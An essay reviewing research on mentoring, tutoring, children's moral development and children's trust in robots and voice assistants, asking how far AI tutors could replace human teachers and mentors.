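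Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026) reviews two large trials of the programme, one launched in 1991 with 1,138 youths and one in 2018 with 1,358. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, helped to pay for the later trial. Participants in both trials were about 12 on average. Researchers randomly chose which youths to offer a mentor straight away and which to keep waiting, for 18 months in the 1991 trial and four years in the 2018 one.

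| Outcome | Trial and follow-up | Had to wait | Offered a mentor | Source of data | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started using illegal drugs | 1991, after 18 months | 12% | 6% | Youths' reports | Yes |
| Started drinking alcohol | 1991, after 18 months | 27% | 19% | Youths' reports | Borderline |
| Violence-related delinquency | 2018, after 4 years | 43% | 30% | Youths' and parents' reports | Yes |
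| Recurring substance use | 2018, after 4 years | 31% | 18% | Youths' reports | Yes |
| Arrested | 2018, after 4 years | 13% | 9% | Official records | No |
| Ever enrolled in college | 1991, after 21 to 23 years | 51% | 61% | Official records | Yes |
| Became a teenage parent | 1991, after 21 to 23 years | 31% | 26% | Official records | Borderline |

These figures compare everyone who was offered a mentor, including those who never got one, with everyone who had to wait. That keeps the comparison fair, but it understates the effect of having a mentor. In the 2018 trial, the agencies found mentors for only 68 per cent of the youths they were supposed to match. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the 13-point drop in violence-related delinquency implies a drop of about 19 points (13 ÷ 0.68) among those who had a mentor.

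The smaller numbers in this table are probably more reliable than the striking ones. The 1991 trial measured 48 outcomes after 18 months and found clear benefits on eight of them. Chance alone would produce two or three clear differences among 48, in either direction, so some of the eight are probably real, but nobody can say which. The youths with mentors reported hitting people about a third less often, yet the trial found no clear effect on fighting, stealing or damaging property. In the 2018 trial, the researchers got reports on delinquency from 84 per cent of the youths who had to wait for a mentor but only 75 per cent of those offered one. If the missing youths were the most troubled, the programme would look better than it was. Grateful families may also have described their children too favourably. Arrests are free of both problems, but the difference in arrests was too small to rule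 out chance.

In their report on the 2018 trial, DuBois, Herrera and Rivera also found that the youths gained in self-control, social skills and mood, and had fewer friends who were a bad influence. Their caregivers' parenting improved too. Many other outcomes showed no clear effect, though nearly all leaned in the programme's favour.

Bell and Petkova (2023), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors*, linked the 1991 participants to American tax records. They found the ten-point rise in college attendance but no detectable difference in income by the participants' early thirties, though the sample was too small to rule out a gain of as much as 18 per cent. They therefore turned to a larger set of records from the programme's Boston office, where applicants who got a mentor earned 19 per cent more between the ages of 20 and 25 than those who never did. This comparison is weaker because no lottery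 decided who got a mentor. Boys often went without because too few men volunteered, which was largely a matter of chance, but staff also used their own judgement in making matches.

In Bell and Petkova's account, the programme told its volunteers not to act as tutors, so the rise in college attendance is very unlikely to have come from help with schoolwork. Adults who taught these children nothing on the syllabus seem to have changed what the children did at 18. This is the best evidence for the second claim in the argument from displacement, that contact with mentors gives children something besides instruction.

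A typical pair spent about 220 hours together in total, around 3 per cent of the time an average parent spends with a child. Nadia saw her tutor, Mr Adeyemi, for an hour a week, 40 weeks a year, so she would need five and a half years to reach 220 hours. He also spent some of that time teaching fractions, and her mother and grandmother already did some of what a Big Sister does. The trials leave little doubt that losing a mentor could matter to a child with few other adults, but they suggest Nadia would lose less.

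Shorter programmes can still have lasting effects. In Germany, where schools sort children into academic and other tracks at about ten, Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2025) found that children from poorer families who got a mentor for one year through a lottery were 20 per cent more likely to enter a high track. Earlier German results cited by Bell and Petkova suggest that assigned mentors may also make children more prosocial. However, mentoring programmes vary a good deal, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Raposa and colleagues found that the average benefit was modest.

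### Mentors whom nobody assigned

Most children who have a mentor at school found one without a programme. For example, a coach might give a girl a lift home and ask what she wants to do after school, or a history teacher might let a boy eat lunch in his classroom. A school could lose this kind of contact without anyone deciding to cut it, because it isn't on any timetable.

*How Informal Mentoring by Teachers, Counselors, and Coaches Supports Students' Long-Run Academic Success* (Kraft, Bolves and Hurd, 2023) estimates that having such a mentor raises college attendance by 9.4 percentage points, with the largest effects among poorer students. FutureEd's summary of the research, *From the Field*, adds that students with mentors failed 22 to 35 per cent fewer courses. Students were more likely to find a mentor in schools with smaller classes and a strong sense of belonging.

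The estimate of 9.4 points is reassuringly close to the ten points from the randomised trial. But teachers choose whom to mentor, and they may well choose students who would have gone to college anyway. The effect held up when Kraft and colleagues adjusted for students' characteristics and tested how far hidden differences could explain it. Adjustment still can't rule out such differences as well as random assignment can, so the estimate may be somewhat too high.

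If the estimate is roughly right, it matters how schools use AI tutors. A program that marks homework could give a teacher time for the lunchtime conversation. But if an AI tutor let a school put 40 pupils in a room with one supervisor, that conversation would be less likely, even if every pupil learned more mathematics.

### When the adult goes away

Losing a mentor may be worse for a child, in some ways, than never having one. In a 2002 paper, Jean Grossman and Jean Rhodes reanalyzed the 1991 trial by how long each match had lasted. Youths whose matches lasted a year or more gained the most, while those whose matches ended within a few months did worse on some measures than youths who had been offered no mentor. Bell and Petkova cite this work to suggest that a failed relationship may leave a child less willing to trust.

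The length of a match isn't random, because a volunteer is more likely to give up on a boy who keeps missing their meetings, and whatever makes him miss them may also make him do badly later. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than the evidence of benefit from the same trial, but it is still closely relevant to what happened to Nadia. When a school lets Mr Adeyemi go in November, she loses a tutor's help, as she would if the school had never hired one, but she also loses a relationship that had already begun and may conclude that adults don't stay long. Letting him finish the year would cost the school little.

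In 2020, governments closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, the largest withdrawal of teachers in living memory. Families did not choose the closures, which covered whole countries at once, so there is less reason to worry that the children who lost their teachers were different to begin with. Children's learning suffered, and many parents reported that their children were lonely or hard to manage. But the closures also took away classmates, sport, clubs and sometimes meals, while relatives fell ill and parents lost jobs. Many children also saw more of their parents, who are mentors too. There is therefore no way to work out how much of the harm came from losing teachers.

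Full-time online schools were operating in ordinary times before the pandemic, so studying them avoids some of those problems. In 2015 a research centre at Stanford compared pupils in American online charter schools with similar pupils in ordinary public schools and found that the online pupils made much less progress, especially in mathematics. But families choose online schools, often after bullying, illness or a falling-out with the old school, so two pupils with the same test scores in spring may be in very different states by September. The online pupils also had fewer classmates around them. And because the study compared test scores, it provides almost no evidence about whether the online pupils became less kind or less able to make up after a quarrel.

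Both cases are evidence against the idea that children need only a screen and a syllabus, but they are poor guides to what happens when a school replaces one weekly hour of human tutoring with an AI tutor and changes nothing else in the child's day.

### How much of tutoring is the relationship?

The economists Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled randomised trials of human tutoring and found effects in line with the average given earlier. The National Student Support Accelerator estimates that intensive tutoring produces gains of three to more than 15 months of learning. It says effective tutoring depends on frequent and consistent sessions, good instruction, attention to what the individual student gets wrong, and a relationship that keeps the student coming. An AI tutor could plausibly supply the first three, so how well it could replace a human tutor depends largely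 on how much of the benefit comes from the relationship.

Trials of tutoring compare children who get all four with children who get none of them, so they can't separate the effect of each. The Accelerator cites research suggesting that seeing the same tutor each time improves attendance, motivation and learning. This suggests that the relationship matters, but the benefit could also come from the tutor learning which mistakes a child makes, which a program could record.

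Some of the benefit doesn't depend on a relationship. In the Eedi trial, a short typed chat with a teacher about a wrong answer helped students far more than a prewritten hint, though a few minutes of text leaves little time to form a bond. But the trial measured success on the next try, and a relationship would be more likely to matter midway through the school year, when a bored student has to decide whether to attend.

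A cleaner test would give every child the same lessons but randomly assign some to one tutor for the whole year and others to a different tutor each week, with full notes passed on. Suppose the children with one tutor gained 0.35 standard deviations and the others gained 0.25. Keeping the same tutor would then account for the difference of 0.10, a little under a third of the first group's gain. Researchers would also need to measure friendships and behaviour, since a tutor like Mr Adeyemi might help children most in those areas.

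Even with that result, we could not divide the benefit into separate shares for the relationship and the instruction. If a child attends 40 sessions with a tutor she likes and 20 with one she doesn't, and learns equally in each session, then removing the relationship halves the benefit, while removing the instruction eliminates it. The shares add up to 150 per cent because the relationship works by getting her to the lessons. In such a case, an AI tutor might do nearly as well as a person if an adult, who wouldn't need to know any mathematics, made sure she sat down to use it.

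## How do children come to know and care about right and wrong?

A good teacher seems to make a child somewhat less aggressive for several years, but the Zurich results don't show how. A ten-year-old who jeers at a classmate for getting a sum wrong may not realise that jeering does any harm. He may also realise it and not care, or care but fail to stop himself. Psychologists and philosophers have several accounts of how children overcome these failings, and adults play a different role in each. If their main role is to give reasons, a program could take over a good deal of it, but much less if children act only on reasons that come from someone they trust.

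### Rules from adults and rules among equals

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children about the rules of marbles and told them stories about lies, thefts and punishments. He concluded that children have two moralities, each growing out of a different kind of relationship.

In Piaget's account, children's first morality comes from adults. A six-year-old looks up to his parents but can't see the point of most of their rules, so he treats the rule against lying as a fact of nature, like the fact that pebbles sink. He judges people by whether they broke a rule, not by what they meant to do. In one of Piaget's best-known pairs of stories, one boy breaks fifteen cups by accident and another breaks a single cup while stealing jam. Many young children thought the first boy was naughtier. More than three-quarters of the children under eight believed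 that objects punish wrongdoers, so that a rotten bridge might give way because the boy crossing it had stolen apples.

The second morality comes from dealing with equals. No player in a game of marbles can give the others orders, so the players argue until they agree, and each has to consider how a rule looks to the others. Piaget found that children up to the age of seven or eight said whatever an adult commanded was fair. From about eight to eleven, they insisted on equal treatment, even against an adult's wishes. At eleven or twelve, they began to make allowances, such as for younger players. One ten-year-old preferred forgiveness to revenge because "there is no end" to revenge.

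Piaget thought that adult authority might be a necessary step but could not produce a sense of justice, because a child who only obeys has not agreed to anything. He compared the average parent to an unintelligent government that keeps piling up laws. But he also thought that an adult who treats a child as an equal, and teaches by example more than by instruction, has an enormous influence. On this account, a program that only gives instructions would do no more for a child's sense of justice than a parent who only gives orders.

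Piaget's interviews show that older children judge differently from younger ones, but they don't show that arguing with friends causes the change. The psychologist Ann Kruger tested this idea in 1992. She had girls of about eight discuss moral dilemmas with either another girl or their mothers, and those who had talked with another girl reasoned better afterwards. But Kruger measured reasoning, and children don't always act on what they say. For example, the six- and seven-year-olds in Piaget's study said that hitting back was naughty but kept doing it.

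### Stages of reasoning and a school run by vote

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended Piaget's work to adolescents in the late 1950s. He asked them, for instance, whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. Kohlberg was more interested in their reasons than their answers, and he sorted the reasons into six stages. At the first two, people think of punishment and of what they will get in return. At the third, they think of trust and of what others expect from a good person. At the fourth, they think of the laws that hold a society together. At the last two, they appeal to rights and principles by which one can judge the laws themselves.

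On this account, an adult helps a child towards the next stage by asking questions and withholding the answers. F. Clark Power, who worked with Kohlberg for years, writes in *Building Democratic Community* that Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt showed that such discussions measurably raised pupils' stage. This is probably the part of a teacher's moral work that a language model could take over most easily, since it can keep asking questions as long as a pupil wants to argue.

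But children who give better reasons do not always behave better. Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which groups of three children, aged 8 to 18, decided how much money to share with another group. Older children gave more elaborate reasons, both for sharing and for keeping the money, but shared no more than younger ones.

Kohlberg himself came to think that discussion was not enough. After visiting a kibbutz school in Israel in 1969, he helped set up the Cluster School near Harvard, which opened in 1974 as the first "just community" school. Students and teachers each had one vote at a weekly meeting, where they made the rules and settled disputes. When thefts began in the first year, many students were unconcerned, but those at the meeting passed a rule against stealing. The following year someone stole nine dollars from a student. One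 girl argued that the theft was everyone's fault, because people didn't care about the community. A boy objected that a bank doesn't knock on his door for money after a robbery. A large majority voted that everyone should chip in to pay the victim back, at about fifteen cents each.

Adults had an active role in this democracy. On a trip to see a film, students lit cigarettes after voting not to smoke, and when no teacher stepped in, Kohlberg stopped the projector himself. He wanted teachers to withhold their opinions at some times and speak up for the community at others, which most of them found hard. Power writes that giving students a vote was easy compared with building a community they cared about.

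Ten years after leaving, former Cluster students were more likely than their peers to have voted in local elections and to have worked with others on community problems. But teenagers who joined an experimental democratic school may already have been more public-spirited, and voting doesn't show that they were kinder. Host and colleagues (1998) found that schools differ in moral atmosphere, meaning the norms and values that students think they share, even after accounting for how well the students reason about moral questions. So schools seem to have a moral character of their own, as Kohlberg came to believe, though this doesn't establish how much that character affects what students do.

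### What three-year-olds already know

Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen, American psychologists who work in what they call social domain theory, hold that Piaget and Kohlberg underestimated young children. They ask children simple questions, such as whether it would be all right to hit someone, or to call the teacher by her first name, if the teacher said they could. Three-year-olds tend to say that hitting would still not be all right and give a reason such as "because it hurts", but they accept that the teacher can decide about her name. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies support the view that preschoolers are beginning to make real moral judgments. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* explains that critics of Kohlberg thought his complicated stories had hidden this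 ability.

Children also act on the distinction between moral rules and conventions. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a convention. They also held outsiders to moral rules but expected only members of their own group to follow its conventions.

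Children may learn that some acts are wrong from the victims rather than from adults' rules. In the 1970s, Larry Nucci and Turiel observed that when an American preschooler hit another child or took a toy, other children responded, often by crying or complaining, and so did adults. When a child broke a convention, such as where to sit for a snack, usually only an adult responded. On this account, children learn that hitting is wrong largely by hitting and being hit, and they depend on adults mainly to learn customs.

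The theory is strongest on simple cases. Killen has studied harder ones, in which children must weigh fairness against loyalty to a group that wants to keep someone out. Adults also disagree about where the boundaries are. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* gives the example of abortion, which some people regard as a private choice and others as a moral wrong. Mockery is a hard case for a ten-year-old because it looks like joking. Leo has known since he was three that he mustn't hit people, but he may still need someone to tell him how his joke affected another person.

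### From knowing to caring

A child can know that an act is wrong without caring. In 1988, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children about a boy who steals sweets. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong but expected the thief to feel happy because he now had the sweets. Most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad. Malti and Krettenauer (2013), in *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, pooled studies of this kind and found that children who expect wrongdoers to feel bad tend to behave better. The effects were modest (0.26 standard deviations for prosocial behaviour and 0.39 for antisocial behaviour). The link with antisocial behaviour was stronger when children said how they themselves would feel than when they said how a character in a story would feel.

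The American psychologist Martin Hoffman thought parents build this feeling by the way they discipline. When a girl pushes her brother off a swing, her father can punish her, turn cold towards her, or point out that her brother is crying because she pushed him and his knee hurts. Hoffman called these responses power assertion, love withdrawal, and induction. The first two lead her to think about the punishment or whether her father still loves her, while induction turns her attention to her brother. She feels some of his distress and knows she caused it. That combination is a useful kind of guilt, because she can relieve it by helping him up. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* reports that Hoffman considered induction the most effective of the three for this reason.

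Most of the support for his theory is correlational, and this may partly be because calm children are easier to reason with. Even so, induction fits well with domain theory because it draws attention to harm, which young children already give as their reason for condemning an act. Adults also need little more than words and good timing to use it.

### A bond that predicts conscience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent decades studying why some children accept their parents' rules as their own while others obey only when someone is watching. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) draws on three studies that each repeatedly assessed children from about 100 families, one starting in toddlerhood and two in infancy.

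The researchers mostly watched what children did. To measure guilt, they rigged a precious object to fall apart. A woman the child knew showed the child the object, got a promise to be careful and handed it over. When it broke, she expressed mild regret and paused for 60 seconds, during which the child might look away, tense up, confess or apologise. She later brought back an intact copy and reassured the child. To measure conduct, the researchers left children alone with attractive toys that a parent had forbidden, with a dull job such as tidying up, or with a game they could hardly win without cheating.

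Kochanska's central idea is the "mutually responsive orientation", a bond in which parent and child respond readily to each other and enjoy each other's company. In *Pathways to conscience*, Kochanska, Forman and colleagues (2005) observed this bond between mothers and children at 9, 14 and 22 months. A stronger bond predicted more guilt after a mishap at 45 months. It also indirectly predicted better conduct at 56 months. Children with a stronger bond enjoyed being with their mothers more at 33 months and did what their mothers asked more willingly, and such children later behaved better. Their mothers also used less force, but this did not explain the link once the researchers accounted for the children's enjoyment and willingness.

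The effect seems to last into the school years. Kochanska and Murray (2000), in *Mother–Child Mutually Responsive Orientation and Conscience Development*, assessed 83 children at early school age. The bond in the toddler and preschool years predicted the children's conscience, even after allowing for how strong their conscience had been earlier. Kochanska, Koenig and colleagues (2010), in *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years, moral self*, followed 100 children. Parents and teachers gave better behaviour ratings at nearly seven to those who had kept their parents' rules when alone between about two and four.

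The bond matters more for some children than for others. *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997) followed 103 toddlers, 90 of them to the age of five. Gentle discipline predicted conscience mainly in the fearful children, and a secure, responsive relationship with the mother predicted it mainly in the fearless ones. Kochanska's explanation is that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child uneasy enough to take it in. A fearless child hardly notices a mild rebuke and gets angry at a harsher one, so he has to be motivated instead by liking his mother and wanting to go along with her. *Annual Research Review* (2025), on early conduct problems, cites a related finding that a good bond predicted fewer such problems only among young children who showed relatively little guilt or feeling for others.

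None of this was a randomised trial, so inherited temperament may explain part of the link. *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families* (2013) describes one experiment by Kochanska that came close to the question. She randomly assigned 186 mothers either to learn to follow their toddler's lead in play or to play as usual, for ten weeks. Children in both groups became more cooperative and socially competent, and the only possible advantage of child-led play was that the gains in cooperation lasted longer. She did not measure guilt or whether children followed rules when alone. The number of minutes mothers played each day made no difference. The amount of child-led play they actually provided did, but that amount was not randomly assigned.

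The evidence for the bond's influence is therefore good but not conclusive, and it concerns parents, mostly mothers, in the first years of life. By the time children meet a teacher, their consciences have begun to form but are still developing. Children's scores on one assessment typically had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 with their scores on the next, so more than half of the variation in later scores could reflect other influences and measurement error.

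### Example and habit

Children also learn conduct by copying it. Kochanska and Aksan report that toddlers who eagerly imitated their mothers in teaching games had more mature consciences at four. In experiments James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, schoolchildren won prizes in a game and could give some of them to charity after watching someone else play. They gave more if that person had given, but preaching about generosity had little effect on what they did. Snarey and Samuelson list Kohlberg's three methods of moral education as dilemma discussions, the just community, and moral exemplars, who are people whose conduct pupils might admire.

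Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we become good mainly through habit. We become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. A small boy, for example, lets others go first because his father insists. After a few hundred times he does it unasked, and eventually he would feel uncomfortable pushing in. Arguments come later, and they have little effect on someone who hasn't already learned to like and dislike the right things. On this view adults are indispensable, because someone has to insist on the acts before the child can understand the reasons for them.

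Piaget would have objected that a boy who obeys a few hundred times learns only to obey. Kochanska's work may reconcile this objection with the idea that repetition builds character. She distinguishes a child who tidies up only while his mother supervises him from one who takes on the job as his own, and she found that children who took on the job as their own behaved better when alone. Repetition may well build character when the child is willing, but no experiment has separated the effect of habit from everything else that good parents do.

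### One mocked answer

Nadia writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 on the board. Leo calls out that his little sister could do that one, and several children laugh. Nadia sits down and doesn't raise her hand for the rest of the week. Their teacher, Ms Reyes, has taught the class since September.

The teacher could tell Leo, truthfully, that nobody may call out in lessons. But that treats the offence as a breach of convention, and Leo might conclude that his only mistake was not putting his hand up. Hoffman would have her take him aside and explain that Nadia had volunteered, was close to getting it right, and now won't try. Leo may not have noticed this, because he was looking at his friends when they laughed.

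Ms Reyes can let him see that she minds what he did. In a small study from 1979, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues found that toddlers were more likely to make amends when their mothers explained the harm with feeling than when they explained it flatly. But *From parental psychological control to hidden emotional pressure* (2026) warns against parents dwelling on their own sacrifice or disappointment, because the child learns to look after the parent's feelings instead of understanding what he did. *How parents leverage guilt and pride* (2025) reviews research in which this kind of pressure damaged relationships between adolescents and parents in Hong Kong and the United States. Ms Reyes can say that she was sorry to see him hurt Nadia, but she shouldn't say that he has ruined her week.

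Ms Reyes might also keep Leo in at break. Piaget called such punishment expiation, since it makes Leo suffer but does nothing to make up for the harm to Nadia. He thought older children come to prefer making amends. Ms Reyes could ask Nadia whether she wants an apology, then have Leo take the class through one of his own wrong answers, so that everyone feels a little safer being wrong. Leo may do it grudgingly. Aristotle would expect that the first time, and would have him do it again when the occasion arose.

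How Leo takes Ms Reyes's rebuke probably depends on what he already thinks of her. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, measured how forcefully parents in 102 families controlled their children at four and a half. The researchers asked the children at eight whether they could rely on each parent, and assessed their values, helpfulness and responsiveness at ten and twelve. More forceful control was associated with worse results only among children who thought less well of the parent. A second study, of 200 families with preschoolers, found the same pattern for mothers but not for fathers. If teachers are like parents in this respect, a child's history with a teacher affects how he takes a rebuke. Ms Reyes stopped other children from laughing at Leo's reading last autumn, so he has reason to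 believe she is being fair. If a supply teacher he met that morning said the same words, he might feel picked on.

The children who laughed gave Leo what he wanted, and a private talk with him wouldn't influence them. Power describes a teacher who punished a girl for letting a boy copy her homework, which the girl had thought of as helping. The teacher then asked the class whether anyone thought this wasn't cheating. No one raised a hand, but after the lesson another student asked the girl for her homework. To change what the class finds funny, Ms Reyes would have to ask what they really think about laughing at mistakes, listen to answers she dislikes, and let them work out a rule they are willing to keep.

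### What a program could supply

The accounts disagree about emphasis, but between them they call for four things:

1. Reasons. A language model can point out how a remark hurts someone, and it can question a child as patiently as Kohlberg could wish. It has to find out about the remark first, though, and a tutor on Leo's tablet would not have seen Nadia sit down.
2. Example. A program can respond politely to the tenth wrong answer in a row, and a child may copy its manners. But patience costs it nothing. Ms Reyes is tired by Thursday afternoon, and children who notice that she stays kind anyway have something to admire.
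3. Accountability to someone who can be hurt. A program can remind Leo that he owes Nadia an apology, but it can't stand in for her, and he can't let it down as he can let down his teacher.
4. Practice with peers. A program can set two children a problem to argue over, or help Leo rehearse what he will say to Nadia. The argument and the apology themselves need other children.

A child's trust in an adult probably affects how much the child learns from that adult's reasons, example and demands, though trust alone teaches nothing. So a program that gives excellent reasons may still have little effect if children don't see it as someone whose approval matters.

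The worry about AI tutors assumes that adults are central to children's moral development, which two of the accounts only partly support. For Piaget and the domain theorists, children learn much of what they know about fairness and harm from one another, so an hour away from a teacher matters less than whether the child spends it interacting with other children. Suppose every child in the class does fractions on a tablet with headphones on. Nadia benefits because nobody hears her wrong answer or laughs at it. But even with Ms Reyes in the room, Leo doesn't learn how his jokes affect people, and the class never has to decide how to treat someone who gets a sum wrong.

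## Do children trust and learn from a machine as they do from a person?

For more than twenty years, psychologists have studied whom children believe, first with people and later with robots and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. But believing someone about facts is only one kind of trust. A child may accept everything Alexa says about penguins without caring about disappointing it.

### Measuring whom a child believes

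Selective trust is a child's choice of whom to believe, based on signs such as past accuracy or familiarity. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tested those two signs against each other. Each of 61 children aged three to five watched films of two female teachers, one from the child's own preschool and one the child didn't know.

1. A man put an object that children couldn't name, such as a rubber squeegee, on a table between the teachers. The experimenter asked the child which teacher she would like to ask about it. One teacher then called it a "snegg" and the other a "hoon", and the child said which name she thought was right.
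2. The teachers named four familiar things. One got them all right, while the other got them all wrong, for example by calling a brush a plate. For half the children, the teacher they knew was the one who made the mistakes.
3. The child saw more strange objects and again chose whom to ask and whom to believe.

At the start, children of all three ages favoured their own teacher. Her mistakes barely changed the three-year-olds' choices, although they knew that a brush isn't a plate. Four-year-olds who had seen her get everything wrong no longer preferred either woman, and five-year-olds lost even more trust in her. Accuracy therefore starts to outweigh familiarity at about four or five. Three-year-olds can also choose between two strangers on this basis if one is clearly more accurate. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025)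 conclude from earlier research that the preference for reliable speakers is robust by four and stable at five.

The teachers in the films also rated how close they were to each child and how often they clashed. Neither rating predicted whom the child asked. In this small sample, at least, children didn't need a warm relationship with their teacher to believe what she told them about an object.

Five-year-olds can revise what they have already learned. In a study by Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, two strangers each pointed to a different object and called it the "mido". The 42 children found out only afterwards that one of the women misnamed ordinary things. When asked again which object was the mido, 69 per cent picked the one the accurate woman had pointed to.

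But a speaker's accuracy can mislead children. Mou and colleagues sent a stranger into a kindergarten room where a child was playing alone. The stranger named the child's parents and invited the child out to a car to collect a present. When a woman gave the right names, 47 per cent of the five- and six-year-olds went with her, but only one child did when she got them wrong. Three- and four-year-olds went about as often either way (69 and 57 per cent). The groups had only about 15 children each, but there is a clear danger that someone who is right about everything a child can check will still mislead her about other things. Nadia might come to trust her tutoring program because it is right about fractions, and then trust its advice about her friend too.

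### When one of the speakers is a machine

Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman gave three-year-olds a version of this task with two small humanoid robots. According to The Psychologist, one robot in the films named a hairbrush and a teddy bear correctly and the other got the names wrong. The children then preferred the accurate robot's word for an unfamiliar object.

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, had 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watch either a robot or an adult. The children accepted new words from the accurate robot about as readily as from the accurate adult. When the robot or adult made mistakes, the younger children lost more trust in the robot than in the adult, while the older children treated the two alike. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found something similar among 180 Chinese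 preschoolers, who were four on average. The children based their trust in robots and voice assistants on how accurate these had been, but kept trusting people who had been wrong.

Young children seem to give people a benefit of the doubt that they don't give machines. One reason may be that they look for a motive behind a person's mistake. If an adult calls a brush a plate, for example, a child may think she is joking. In an experiment with 111 children aged three to six, Stower, Kappas and Sommer found that children thought an unreliable person was acting on purpose, but not an unreliable robot.

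In the same experiment, when the person and the robot had both been accurate, children tended to prefer the robot's name for a new object. They also mostly chose the robot when asked whom they would tell a secret to, want as a friend and prefer as a teacher, according to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. The children were watching videos online, though, and robots are new to most of them, so some of this enthusiasm would probably wear off. But Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found that three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent person, while five-year-olds put accuracy first.

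Children's trust also depends on what they are asking about. Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch reported in 2022 that children aged four to five and seven to eight tended to trust a voice assistant about facts, such as what an animal eats, and a person about personal matters. The older children made this distinction more clearly. They knew that the assistant could look things up on the internet, and that a person knows things about herself that aren't online.

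Young adults divide questions between AI and people in much the same way. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 102 Colombian university students 30 imaginary situations and a slider running from complete preference for an AI program to complete preference for a person. They analysed the choices with a model in which evidence builds up towards one option until it reaches a threshold. On average the students started almost exactly halfway between the two (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1), so they had no general leaning towards either. Evidence then built up quickly towards the AI on factual questions (a rate of −1.26) and more slowly towards the person on social ones (0.70). However, the situations were hypothetical, and no answer ever turned out to be wrong.

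The experiments with children mostly used robots and voice assistants that spoke a few scripted lines. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, before language models could hold much of a conversation. A child who has talked with an AI tutor for a month knows far more about it than a child in these experiments knows about the robot, and could trust it more or less as a result.

### Reading with a smart speaker

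Ying Xu's experiments come closer to tutoring, because the children had to learn something from a conversation. In a 2021 study, she and her colleagues randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six to hear a picture book read by either an adult or a smart speaker. Both partners paused to ask questions and responded to the answers, and the speaker gave a hint if a child got stuck. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center says Xu uses questions such as how a character feels or what will happen next.

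A second experiment, published in 2022, divided 117 children of the same ages into four groups. Half heard the story from the speaker and half from an adult. Within each half, some children answered questions during the story and others only listened. This design separates the effect of the partner from the effect of the questions.

The questions improved comprehension about equally whether the speaker or the adult asked them, which fits the results with toddlers on video chat.

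In the 2021 study, children answered the adult more often and at greater length than they answered the smart speaker, and their answers were more relevant and used a wider range of words. They pronounced their words more clearly for the smart speaker, perhaps because they expected it to mishear them. Xu thinks the thoughts and questions that children volunteer are what make conversation valuable, and that AI still encourages too few of them.

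A single story read by a machine can hardly harm a child. The harm would come from hundreds of evenings with a partner to whom the child says less, and these experiments were far too short to measure it. They may also make the machine look better than it would against a parent, because the adult was a researcher asking planned questions. A parent can relate the story to the child's life, for example by saying that the bear looks like the one they saw at the zoo.

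Newer programs built on language models can follow a child's own ideas. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested Mathemyths, a program that uses the language model GPT-4 to make up stories with children and introduce mathematical terms. The children learned about as much as those who made up stories with a person. But Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that children aged four to eight had more misunderstandings with a similar storytelling program than with a human partner, and made less effort to clear them up. They often dropped what they had meant and went along with what the program said. So even a program that misunderstands children may give them little practice in clearing up misunderstandings.

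Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, randomly assigned French children aged three to six to sessions led by either a woman or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. In sessions of about 20 minutes, the 62 children who finished the study pointed to and named parts of the body, copied sequences of movements and guessed emotions from postures. On most tasks, who led the session made no significant difference, while older children did better throughout. However, performance in copying sequences improved more steeply with age in the woman's group.

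With only about 30 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also removed most of the advantages a person might have. The woman wore a mask because of Covid-19, stayed as neutral as she could and gave no encouragement or feedback. The robot played recordings of a woman's voice, and an experimenter controlled it from a tablet. The tasks measured children's existing skills more than what they learned. The result shows that preschoolers will follow a robot's instructions for twenty minutes, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a year of lessons.

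### Alive, feeling or knowing?

In 2020, Xu and Mark Warschauer asked children aged three to six what Google's voice assistant was, and 17 per cent called it a human or a girl. Most called it something like a device or a phone, but others gave answers in between, such as that it was like a person but not a person. Only three-year-olds took it for a living being, and all the six-year-olds saw it as an object. Most children thought it could think and remember, but fewer thought it had feelings.

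School-age children know more than younger children about where a machine's intelligence comes from. In a study by Janik Festerling and Iram Siraj, some six- to ten-year-olds reasoned that people put their own intelligence into the machines they build, so a machine could never be cleverer than its maker. Other mistakes last longer. When Griffin Dietz and colleagues showed children two smart speakers connected to the internet, some assumed that each speaker knew only what it had heard itself, as if the speakers were two people.

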